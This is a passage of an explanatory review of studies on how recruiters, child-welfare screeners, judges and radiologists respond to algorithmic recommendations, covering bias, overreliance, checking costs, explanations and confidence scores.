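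If Jobindex had contacted the AI's top candidates automatically, it would have contacted women at 70% of the rate for men. Recruiters choosing from the same list contacted women at 79% of the rate for men, and they came closer still to parity in their own searches afterwards. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of human and AI is more than the sum of its parts.

The evidence is convincing that recruiters picked a more balanced group than the AI offered them, over tens of thousands of vacancies. The evidence that looking at the AI's list made their other choices fairer is much weaker, because recruiters decided for themselves whether to look at it for each vacancy, often based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it seemed.

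The records themselves suggest that the vacancies differed. The ratio for the AI's top candidates was 0.710 on vacancies where recruiters looked at the list and 0.699 on all vacancies together, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. The AI found it easier to recommend women for the first set of jobs, and presumably recruiters did too. That gap of 0.03 is not far short of the 0.04 by which recruiters who looked at the list outperformed those who skipped it. (The paper's text gives the improvement as 0.063, but that is the difference between 0.876 and 0.813, the figures for searches with and without a look at the list.)

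The high ratio for later searches could also arise without any change in how recruiters think. Suppose the database holds equal numbers of men and women, and 20 men and 16 women suit a vacancy. A recruiter who searches from scratch and picks among them at random will contact women at 0.80 times the men's rate. Another recruiter first contacts five men and three women from the AI's list. This removes a larger share of the suitable men than of the suitable women, leaving 15 men and 13 women, so the same random search now gives a ratio of 0.87.

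The main comparison also counts everyone with a CV online, whatever their occupation, so a surplus of vacancies for electricians could lower women's rate even if every recruiter chose fairly. When Kaya and Bogers compared people within the same occupational category, they still found women underrepresented in 74 of 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 for childcare, where most of the CVs belong to women, although it was 1.39 for executives and board directors. Occupation alone therefore does not explain the gap, but this analysis did not separate recruiters who had looked at the AI's list from those who had not.

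The gap also does not seem to come from a few prejudiced recruiters. Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio, so a company has little to gain from finding and retraining the worst offenders.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement is older than these studies. Wilson and colleagues cite four earlier papers, including one by Peng and colleagues (2022), as giving inconsistent answers on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. The three large studies differ in so many ways that no single one can be isolated as the cause:

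| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues | Kaya and Bogers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick three of five, four of them equally good | Pick one of two, 12 times | Find about 23 people to contact |
| Reward | Flat fee | Bonus if the chosen person did well | Their ordinary job |
| Reviewers | Online participants | HR and banking professionals | Working recruiters |
| Time | Four minutes per vacancy | 5 to 30 minutes for the whole hiring survey | Depended on workload |
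| Group membership | Suggested by names and clubs | Labelled, and graded by the generic AI | Hidden in search results |
| Influence of the AI | Very strong | Weak, but in the direction of its bias | Partly corrected |

The task probably matters most. With four equally good candidates, participants had no strong reason to prefer anyone until the AI's recommendation gave them one. The professionals in Italy and Germany had opinions about age, education and income before they saw any grades, and they relied on those opinions even though they were useless for predicting who could add. At Jobindex, the AI did not reject anyone, so if its list left Dana out, a recruiter searching for analysts could still find her CV without having to overturn a decision or even knowing that the AI had passed her over.

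Recruiters who see red and green labels are doing something closer to the American task, at least when candidates are of similar quality, so their employer should expect more deference than Jobindex saw. None of the three studies reports what recruiters do when a clearly stronger candidate has a red label.

Financial incentives explain less than one might expect. The American participants received a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to check the AI, but the European professionals could earn a bonus and still did not work out that its advice was good. They could not find out because they got no feedback between choices. The bonus also complicates the comparison on bias, because the generic AI discriminated but was the more accurate of the two, so participants who wanted to earn as much as possible should have followed it. Jobindex recruiters faced no such conflict, since vacancies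 where they contacted a more even mix of men and women had, if anything, very slightly more positive replies from candidates.

There is little evidence that expertise explains the better result in Denmark. Experience of hiring made no detectable difference among the American participants. The European professionals had plenty of experience, but not in the task they were given, predicting how fast strangers add up numbers, so they may not have used their skills. Experts may also rely on AI differently for reasons that have little to do with judgment. Kaya and Bogers mention a 2022 study by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from a human expert more than those from an AI, and an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than novices when the AI was good.

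Time could explain some of the difference. Wilson and colleagues set a limit that allowed about a minute per qualified candidate, as in real CV screening, and expected it to encourage shortcuts. When Jobindex recruiters skipped the AI's list, the ratio was 0.69 both for the people whose summaries they saw and for those whose CVs they opened, but 0.81 for those they contacted. The ratio improved only after recruiters had opened the CVs, which fits the idea that careful reading helps. But recruiters might also have been trying to build a balanced shortlist, as Kaya and Bogers acknowledge, and the study did not measure how long they spent on each CV. An experiment that gave some reviewers one minute and others five would test the effect of time more directly.

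More information can improve selection. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen with the help of AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from CVs. The higher pass rate doesn't prove that the selection was fair, because the final interviewers could favor the same kinds of candidates as the AI.

Recruiters who could not see names or gender in their search results made the most balanced choices, while the participants who saw gender and nationality labelled and graded still shifted towards the candidates the AI favoured. Hiding group membership alone does not explain the Danish result, because the AI's own list remained skewed while the company hid that information. Balanced shortlists reduced gender bias in some professions but not in those where people had strong preferences, according to a 2019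 study by Peng and others that Kaya and Bogers summarise.

People may respond more to bias they notice than to bias someone tells them about. Wilson and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in which 260 people saw recommendations that favoured either German or Turkish candidates, and relied on them less when they noticed the bias. The European professionals read a general warning and then saw a series of pairs, in each of which the AI's preferred candidate also had grades for education, income and interview that could justify choosing him. The American participants had even less evidence of bias, because each saw severely biased advice for only one vacancy, and an AI that recommends two White men for one job might simply have rated them highest.

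## What reviewers do in child-welfare, court and medical screening

The hiring studies don't show what experienced staff do when a recommendation is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault created a test of this that nobody would run deliberately on real reports of child neglect. The fault showed staff wrong scores, which researchers could later compare with the correct ones.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

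Screeners at Allegheny County's hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for each report. One of its models estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home, and the other estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. If a child scores 18 or more on the removal model, the software labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, but a screener can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

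The child-welfare screening tool draws on county records of earlier welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health. A fault made some database queries return zeros, so part of a family's history could be left out of the score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and studied 11,802 reports in which screeners had a real choice. Most of the scores screeners had seen were right or nearly right.

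Screeners caught many of the scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. A screener relying on the score alone would have treated both groups alike. The outcomes support the screeners' choices, since more than half of the underestimated reports they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others they investigated.

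They did less well with false alarms. Screeners investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those that should not have had it. In other words, they overruled 43% of the wrong labels and 34% of all labels, which shows some ability to tell them apart, but most of the wrong labels still led to an investigation. (The 57% is not quite an overreliance rate. "Wrong" here means that the software miscalculated, and some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.)

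One weakness of the comparison is that the recalculated scores used later versions of the records. Records can change as a case develops, for example when staff identify a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation added some of that information, the comparison overstates how well screeners spotted scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the false zeros.

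Screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after it arrived, but their investigation rate for reports that warranted the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

The screeners who caught the errors still had the details of the call, and they could open the county's records, where the missing history appeared correctly. They had also learned to do the job without a score. A screener who had formed a view of the family from the call and the records didn't need to notice the fault in the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the tool didn't explain its scores. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have satisfied screeners so well that they stopped opening the records. The county never varied these conditions, so nobody knows which mattered.

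### Discretion and the racial gap in Allegheny County

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. Their simulation investigates every child whom the tool labels high risk and no others. After the county supplied better data, they ran the numbers again in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The corrected shares of children investigated are:

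| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The original paper put the first two gaps at 20 and 9 points, so its main finding, that workers did not pass the tool's disparity on to families, still holds after the correction. The last row matters just as much, because it shows that the gap was almost the same before the county had a tool. Workers' discretion prevented a harm that full automation would have caused, without much changing the disparity that already existed.

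A smaller racial gap also doesn't prove that workers picked the right cases to overrule, because random reversals shrink gaps too. Reversing 30% of the tool's decisions at random would have cut this one to about 7 points. The accuracy figures are also inconclusive. Measured against the outcomes the tool predicts, the tool alone was 48.4% accurate and workers were 50.4% accurate in the corrected data, whereas the original paper reported 51.0% for the tool and 46.5% for workers. Stapleton and colleagues now decline to say which is more accurate, and they object to the measure because workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool. The evidence that workers overruled with some skill comes instead from the software fault.

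*Better Together?*, a 2025 field experiment in child protection (not the hiring paper with nearly the same title), found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. With the scores, workers may have compared low-scoring Black children with other low-scoring children instead of relying on a stereotype.

### Judges who follow the advice for some defendants

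Judges often overrule algorithms, and not always because they think the algorithm has made a mistake. In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation of leniency. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of all defendants recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one.

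Judges were especially reluctant to follow the score when it counted against young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young defendants score high, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 points relative to that of older defendants, but it rose by only 4. The score may have been right about the risk in many of these cases, but the judges were also considering how much punishment a young person deserves, which the score does not measure.

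Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Racial disparities did increase in the courts where the score had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which looks like selective adherence. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration. Their simulations suggest that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but made sentences harsher for young defendants.

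The recommendation itself can be examined more closely in Kentucky, where judges already received a rating of low, moderate or high risk before deciding on bail. In June 2011 the legislature added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Before then, judges had waived money bail for only 32% of these defendants, according to McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*.

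Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The recommendation raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Across all risk levels, Black defendants were then 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points.

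This can happen even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two judges each release 30% of low-risk defendants of each group without money bail. The first sees 90 white and 10 Black defendants and responds to the new recommendation by releasing 50% of each group. The second sees 40 white and 60 Black defendants and changes nothing. Across both courts, 44% of white defendants and 33% of Black defendants now avoid money bail.

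Most of the Kentucky gap seems to have arisen this way. When Albright allowed for differences in how individual judges responded, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that an earlier version of the study, from 2019, also found judges overriding low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants. It is unclear why judges who saw more Black defendants responded less. Albright suggests that a recommendation may offer less political protection in racially mixed places, but the link is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural.

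The racial findings come from the 2024 draft, and neither the abstract nor the outline of Albright's April 2025 version mentions them. That version also lowers the estimated increase in lenient decisions for defendants near the cut-off from 50% to between 30% and 40%, because some judges had probably not consulted the ratings before the law required it.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that these tools have had modest effects, or none, on bail and sentencing. These findings don't show how judges would behave under better conditions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) points out that most court studies treat a judge's willingness to follow an algorithm as a fixed trait or as a result of information only the judge has. Studies that assume this reveal little about whether a different screen or procedure would change the judge's decisions.

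### Experiments with risk scores and stereotypes

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen had different online participants predict the same defendants' risk with and without an algorithm's score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm, and could not judge its accuracy or their own. The scores also raised their predictions more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

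Better predictions would not necessarily have produced better decisions. In a second experiment, published in 2021, Green and Chen asked 2,140 laypeople, not judges, to decide whom to detain before trial. A risk score made participants more sensitive to risk, and this shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%, a small effect.

Risk information can also change how judges weigh a defendant's poverty. Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice* describes an experiment in which, when judges had no risk information, a relatively poor defendant had a 45.8% chance of incarceration and a more affluent one had a 59.5% chance. With risk information, poverty made incarceration more likely instead of less. The researchers suggest that judges may see poverty as reducing blame for a past crime but increasing the risk of another. A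 score draws attention to risk, so it can change the decision even if it gives the judge no false information about the defendant.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. To test for automation bias, they compared advice from an algorithm with identical advice from a human expert, in cases where other evidence should have raised doubts. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert in any experiment. This is only limited reassurance, because people who accept all advice uncritically would produce the same result.

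The second experiment, with 904 participants, found selective adherence, meaning that people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed. This happened whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment repeated the test on 1,345 civil servants and did not find the pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but the experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from other differences between the civil servants and the earlier participants.

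### Planted errors in mammograms

Medical researchers have come closer to testing overreliance directly, because they can plant errors in cases where they know the right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 50 mammograms to 27 radiologists, who saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

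| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, readers at all three experience levels did about equally well, so an employer who saw only those cases would have concluded that experience made no difference. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to reach the right answer, but they still got more than half of the images wrong.

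The table does not show how many of these images the radiologists would have misread on their own. A wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can differ only in how soon the patient should return. Even so, the 37-point drop among the most experienced readers is hard to explain without the suggestions, unless the 12 images were much harder than the rest.

### Information, expertise, feedback and prejudice

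The Allegheny screeners and the radiologists were all trained professionals who could examine the evidence themselves. But the screeners had evidence that the faulty calculation had left out, while the radiologists were judging the same images that the AI had supposedly read. A reviewer with separate evidence can disagree with a score without working out what is wrong with it. Another experiment with radiologists, by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), supports this explanation. Information about the patient that the AI lacked improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently improve them. For Dana's recruiter, separate evidence might be a covering letter explaining the three years away from work, provided that the software hasn't scored the letter too.

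Expertise helps, but how the reviewer acquired it probably matters. The screeners had practised making decisions before the tool gave them a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who have always had the tool would catch as many errors. An employer that has used AI screening for ten years may have few recruiters who have ever sorted applications without it.

Few of these reviewers could learn much from their mistakes. A judge finds out when a released defendant commits another crime, but never learns whether a defendant held in jail would have come back for trial. McKay notes that this makes harsh decisions look safer than they are. Child-welfare staff can learn whether an investigation led to services, but not what happened after they closed a report. Recruiters similarly get no feedback on the applicants they reject. In Virginia, judges seemed to use the risk score less over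 time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that they did not find it useful. None of these studies tested whether better feedback would have improved the reviewers' choices.

Prejudice is the hardest of the four to isolate. The Virginia judges' leniency towards white defendants is consistent with prejudice, but the judges may have known things about those defendants that the score left out. In Kentucky, most of the disparity came from differences between judges, so an inspector who checked each judge separately could have found little wrong. The same could happen in a company if a department with mostly white applicants overrides red labels freely while a department with mostly Black applicants accepts them. Reviewing recruiters individually would not explain the resulting racial gap.

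## Why reviewers accept recommendations unchecked, and what explanations change

Dana's file is one click away, but even a recruiter with nothing against career gaps may not open it, because reading it takes time and will usually confirm the label. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat accepting AI advice as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, mostly without realizing it. For example, people rarely let software answer an important email to their boss, because the consequences of a mistake are obvious. They offer this account as an alternative to the view that overreliance is an unavoidable bias.

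### When checking is worth the effort

A simple version of the account needs four quantities. Suppose a share *p* of recommendations is wrong, and that checking a file has a chance *d* of revealing an error if there is one. Catching an error is worth *G* to the recruiter, and checking takes *c* more effort than accepting. Checking is worthwhile for the recruiter when

*p* × *d* × *G* > *c*.

Say that a check takes two minutes and reveals half of all errors, and that the recruiter would give up 20 minutes to catch one. The recruiter then checks only if more than 20% of recommendations are wrong. If the recruiter never overturns a correct recommendation, the results are:

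| Software is right | Expected gain from a check | Recruiter checks? | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.5 minutes | Yes | 87.5% |
| 85% | 1.5 minutes | No | 85% |
| 95% | 0.5 minutes | No | 95% |

An employer that replaced the first system with the second would make slightly worse decisions, because the recruiter would stop checking. The third system is accurate enough to make up for the lack of checking.

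Other features of the job also change *c* and *G*. If a recruiter can reject a whole page of red labels with one click, accepting takes almost no effort, so *c* is nearly the full effort of reading a file. Requiring a written reason for every override raises *c* further, because a recruiter who finds an error then has more work to do. Time pressure also raises *c*, since the two minutes spent on Dana are taken from the other applicants. Flat pay lowers *G*, leaving only conscience, professional pride and the fear that someone will notice a mistake. That fear is weak in screening, because employers seldom learn anything about the people they reject.

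*G* is also the recruiter's own gain from catching an error, which may be much smaller than the employer's or Dana's. If catching an error were worth 60 minutes of the recruiter's time to the employer but only 20 to the recruiter, the employer would want every file checked even when the software was right 85% of the time. The recruiter would still not open them.

People act on what they believe *p* to be, and a recruiter who never opens red files never finds one that was mislabeled. The recruiter can therefore believe for years that the labels are reliable without any evidence.

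### Recruiters given better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a more formal model with the same implication and tested it on 181 professional recruiters. In the model, a recruiter can spend an amount of effort *C* to learn for certain whether a candidate is good. The effort is worthwhile only if, given the AI's recommendation, the chance that the candidate is good is between *C* and 1 − *C*. With *C* at 0.1, the recruiter investigates candidates whose chance is between 10% and 90% and follows the AI on the rest. A more precise AI leaves fewer candidates in that range, so the recruiter investigates less, and total accuracy can fall.

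Dell'Acqua hired the recruiters, all freelancers, for an hour at their usual rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were correct.

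He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems, which were right in nearly all cases, about 85% of cases or about 75% of cases. He told those with a system how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback and then judged 32 without feedback.

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
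| Share of recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the others, which is the experiment's best evidence that accuracy discourages checking. But recruiters with the better AI were not significantly quicker than those with no AI, and all groups clicked to reveal parts of an application about equally often. At 20 seconds each, 44 applications take about 15 minutes, so lack of time did not stop recruiters from reading more.

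The finding that the weaker AI led to better decisions is fragile. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. On Dell'Acqua's other measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence on a ten-point scale, the weaker AI's advantage was borderline statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that a repeat of the experiment would show the same difference in accuracy, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also notes that the two systems were described with different words as well as different percentages. One had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters may have responded more to these words than to the numbers. If so, an employer could keep the better software and describe it more modestly.

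Collins's main objection is that the 85% system alone would have beaten every recruiter group except the one with near-perfect AI, which did about equally well. Recruiters with the 85% system overruled about 26 of every 100 recommendations, but only 15 of the 100 were wrong, so at least 11 of those they overruled must have been right. "Asleep" describes these recruiters poorly. In the model, effort reveals the truth, but recruiters working without AI were right only 72.3% of the time. If reviewers are less accurate than the software and can't tell when it is wrong, extra effort may just produce more bad overrides.

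Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That makes sense if the only aim is to predict a maths score and the employer knows how accurate the software is. Few employers know how accurate their own screening is, and a system that is 85% accurate overall could still make most of its mistakes on people like Dana.

### Time limits, pay and accountability

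The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment had time to spare and could all earn a bonus, so evidence on the effects of time pressure and pay has to come from other studies. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested both using reasoning puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

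Participants in three experiments solved seven puzzles and could consult a chatbot on most or all of them. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

In the first experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, since many people would have given the same wrong answer without help. Overall accuracy is a fairer measure. People without a chatbot were right 45.8% of the time, while those with one were right 71.0% of the time on puzzles where it was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. Having the chatbot also raised participants' confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half its answers were wrong.

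The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit made thinking harder, cutting accuracy on puzzles without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. But when participants consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they followed it 72.3% of the time under the limit and 74.6% without one. In a pooled analysis of all three experiments, surrender was more common under time pressure relative to overriding the chatbot and then getting the puzzle right. The limit made it harder to get the puzzle right after overriding the chatbot, and more people who rejected its wrong answer gave a different wrong answer.

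This weakly supports the idea that hurried reviewers defer more. But participants had to spend part of their 30 seconds typing a question to the chatbot, so the limit made both deferring and checking harder. A recruiter sees the red label without asking for it, so time pressure makes checking harder but leaves accepting as easy as before. It could therefore have a larger effect in screening.

Pay and feedback helped participants catch more of the chatbot's errors. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They overrode the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those who got neither, but still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), which suggests that they had become better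 at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more suspicious.

Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback to the same people, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Feedback may account for much of the combined effect. Someone who copies the chatbot's answer and immediately learns that it was wrong has a good reason to raise their estimate of *p*, but recruiters rarely get that kind of feedback.

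Vasconcelos and colleagues varied only the pay. They asked 114 people to find the true exit of large mazes, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Each correct answer earned one cent for half of the mazes and 50 cents for the other half. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn 50 cents, although they got no feedback during either half.

A bonus can help only if people can find the errors. The formula multiplies *G* by *d*, so if checking reveals nothing, no bonus is large enough to make checking worthwhile. Anyone with enough patience can solve a maze, but the European professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues studied could not reliably tell from an applicant's age or income who was good at adding, even though they too could earn a bonus.

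Accountability could work like pay by giving reviewers a personal stake in deciding correctly. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Shaw and Nave did not test accountability, but they list it among the things that might change how readily people surrender to AI.

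How readily reviewers defer depends heavily on what they have to answer for. A recruiter who overrides Dana's label and interviews her may have to explain the decision if she does badly. Rejecting her requires no explanation, and the recruiter could point to the label if anyone asked. Telling recruiters that they are responsible for their decisions may make them more reluctant to override, unless someone also examines the rejections. Holding them responsible for filling vacancies quickly gives them another reason not to open the files.

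### What a reviewer has to do with an explanation

Designers often hope that an explanation will help reviewers spot a bad recommendation. Suppose Dana's red label comes with the three factors that lowered her score most: short answers, few matching skills and low continuity of employment.

To find the mistake, the recruiter has to realise that "low continuity" refers to the three years Dana spent caring for a parent, confirm the gap in her CV, and decide that it has no bearing on how well she would do the job. Even then, a list of factors does not show whether the gap changed the recommendation. Dana scored 0.43 and the cut-off is 0.5. If the gap lowered her score by 0.02, she would have received a red label anyway, but if it lowered her score by 0.10, she would have passed without it.

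Checking the explanation's three reasons against the file means reading most of it, so the explanation saves the recruiter very little work. A recruiter who reads only the reasons is more inclined to accept the label but has learned nothing about whether it is right.

Many people seem to treat an explanation as a sign that the software is reliable. The best-known evidence comes from Bansal and colleagues (2021), who used tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate, so that accepting more advice would not by itself improve the results. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations in that study seemed to make people accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations.

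Vasconcelos and colleagues think the tasks in such studies are part of the reason. In one study, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, they estimated the calories in a meal from a photograph, and checking the AI's list of ingredients was about as hard as making the estimate. When checking an explanation is about as hard as doing the task, the explanation does not lower *c*, so the cost-benefit account predicts no extra checking.

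### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to directly vary how hard it was to check an AI's suggestions. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In a large maze, checking a highlighted path for walls is far easier than finding the way out.

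The first experiment had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. In the smallest mazes, 10 by 10 squares, highlighting the path made no difference to overreliance, presumably because people could see the answer for themselves. It made no clear difference at 25 by 25 either. At 50 by 50, people with the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often than those without it. Highlighting also reduced overreliance in the experiment on pay.

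The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by giving a new group the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze, which they had to trace square by square. The list contained the same information as the highlighting, but people who had it accepted more wrong suggestions than people with highlighting, and about as many as people with no explanation.

A third version made errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. That sample is too small to conclude that overreliance would disappear in general, but the result fits the others.

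These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance without cognitive forcing, at least in mazes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. If the AI's path crosses a wall, a person can see that the AI is wrong without knowing anything about mazes or AI.

Making checks quick may not be enough, however. Testing the bat-and-ball answer takes one addition, since a ball at 10 cents and a bat at $1.10 would cost $1.20. Many of Shaw and Nave's participants still accepted wrong answers to puzzles like this. One likely reason is that they had no warning. The maze participants had seen the AI make mistakes during practice, but the puzzle participants learned of the chatbot's mistakes only if they were in the group with feedback. A reviewer who believes *p* is close to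 zero won't make even a quick check.

Parts of a hiring decision resemble the maze. If the software rejects someone for lacking a required licence, the dashboard could show the CV's qualifications section, and a recruiter could spot a mistake in seconds. An explanation like "poor match with successful analysts" gives the recruiter nothing to look for. Dana's case falls in between. An explanation that linked "low continuity" to the dates on her CV would let a recruiter easily confirm the gap and see that she had spent it caring for a parent. It still couldn't prove that she deserved an interview, because nobody can check in advance who will be good at a job.

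The researchers also designed the maze explanations so that every wrong suggestion came with a visible error. A language model that summarises Dana's application can produce a fluent case for rejecting her that contains no error as obvious as a path through a wall.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the software's estimate of how likely its recommendation is to be right. It can help a recruiter decide which files to open, but it does not help them verify anything in Dana's file.

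Suppose the software makes 10 mistakes in 100 recommendations. It is 97% confident in 80 of them and 62% confident in the other 20, and both figures are accurate. The first group contains 2.4 mistakes on average and the second 7.6. A recruiter with time to check 20 files would find about two mistakes by choosing at random, but nearly eight by choosing the low-confidence files. Under the assumptions used earlier, a recruiter who knew only that 10% of recommendations were wrong would check nothing, while one who also saw the confidence scores would find it worthwhile to check the 20 uncertain files.

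All of this depends on whether the software's confidence is justified, and bias can undermine it. If the software deducts a little for career gaps, Dana scores just below the cut-off, where low confidence draws the recruiter's attention to her file. If it deducts a lot, she scores 0.10, and the recruiter skips her file because the software recommends rejecting her with high confidence.

A confidence score, like an explanation, can make an AI seem more competent than it is. Shimabukuro, who wrote a commentary on Shaw and Nave's paper with help from the AI model Claude, cites research in which people trusted an AI more when it gave high confidence ratings, even if its information was inaccurate. The commentary also describes a proposal by Lee and colleagues (2025) that AI systems report how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. A recruiter might see, for example, that 97 of the last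 100 recommendations with the same score were right, but the employer would first need to know which ones were right. Shaw and Nave suggest confidence scores as a light prompt for more careful thought, but they did not test them.

### Explanations, perceived fairness and overrides

An explanation can also change whether reviewers think the software is fair. Another study led by Schoeffer (2024) showed people AI recommendations about applicants, with either gender-related or task-related words highlighted. Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025) report in *It's only fair when I think it's fair* that people who considered the AI fairer overrode it less. But the explanations did not affect how likely they were to override either correct or incorrect recommendations. When only task-related words were highlighted, people relied on the AI in a way that reinforced stereotypes.

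Explanations can fail to reveal discrimination. Most recruiters would object if Dana's dashboard listed "female" as a reason for her low score. "Low continuity of employment" sounds like a legitimate concern about the job, even though it may count against women more often because they are more likely to take time off to care for relatives. A vendor could remove every suspicious word from its explanations without changing the scores, and reviewers might then override fewer of them.

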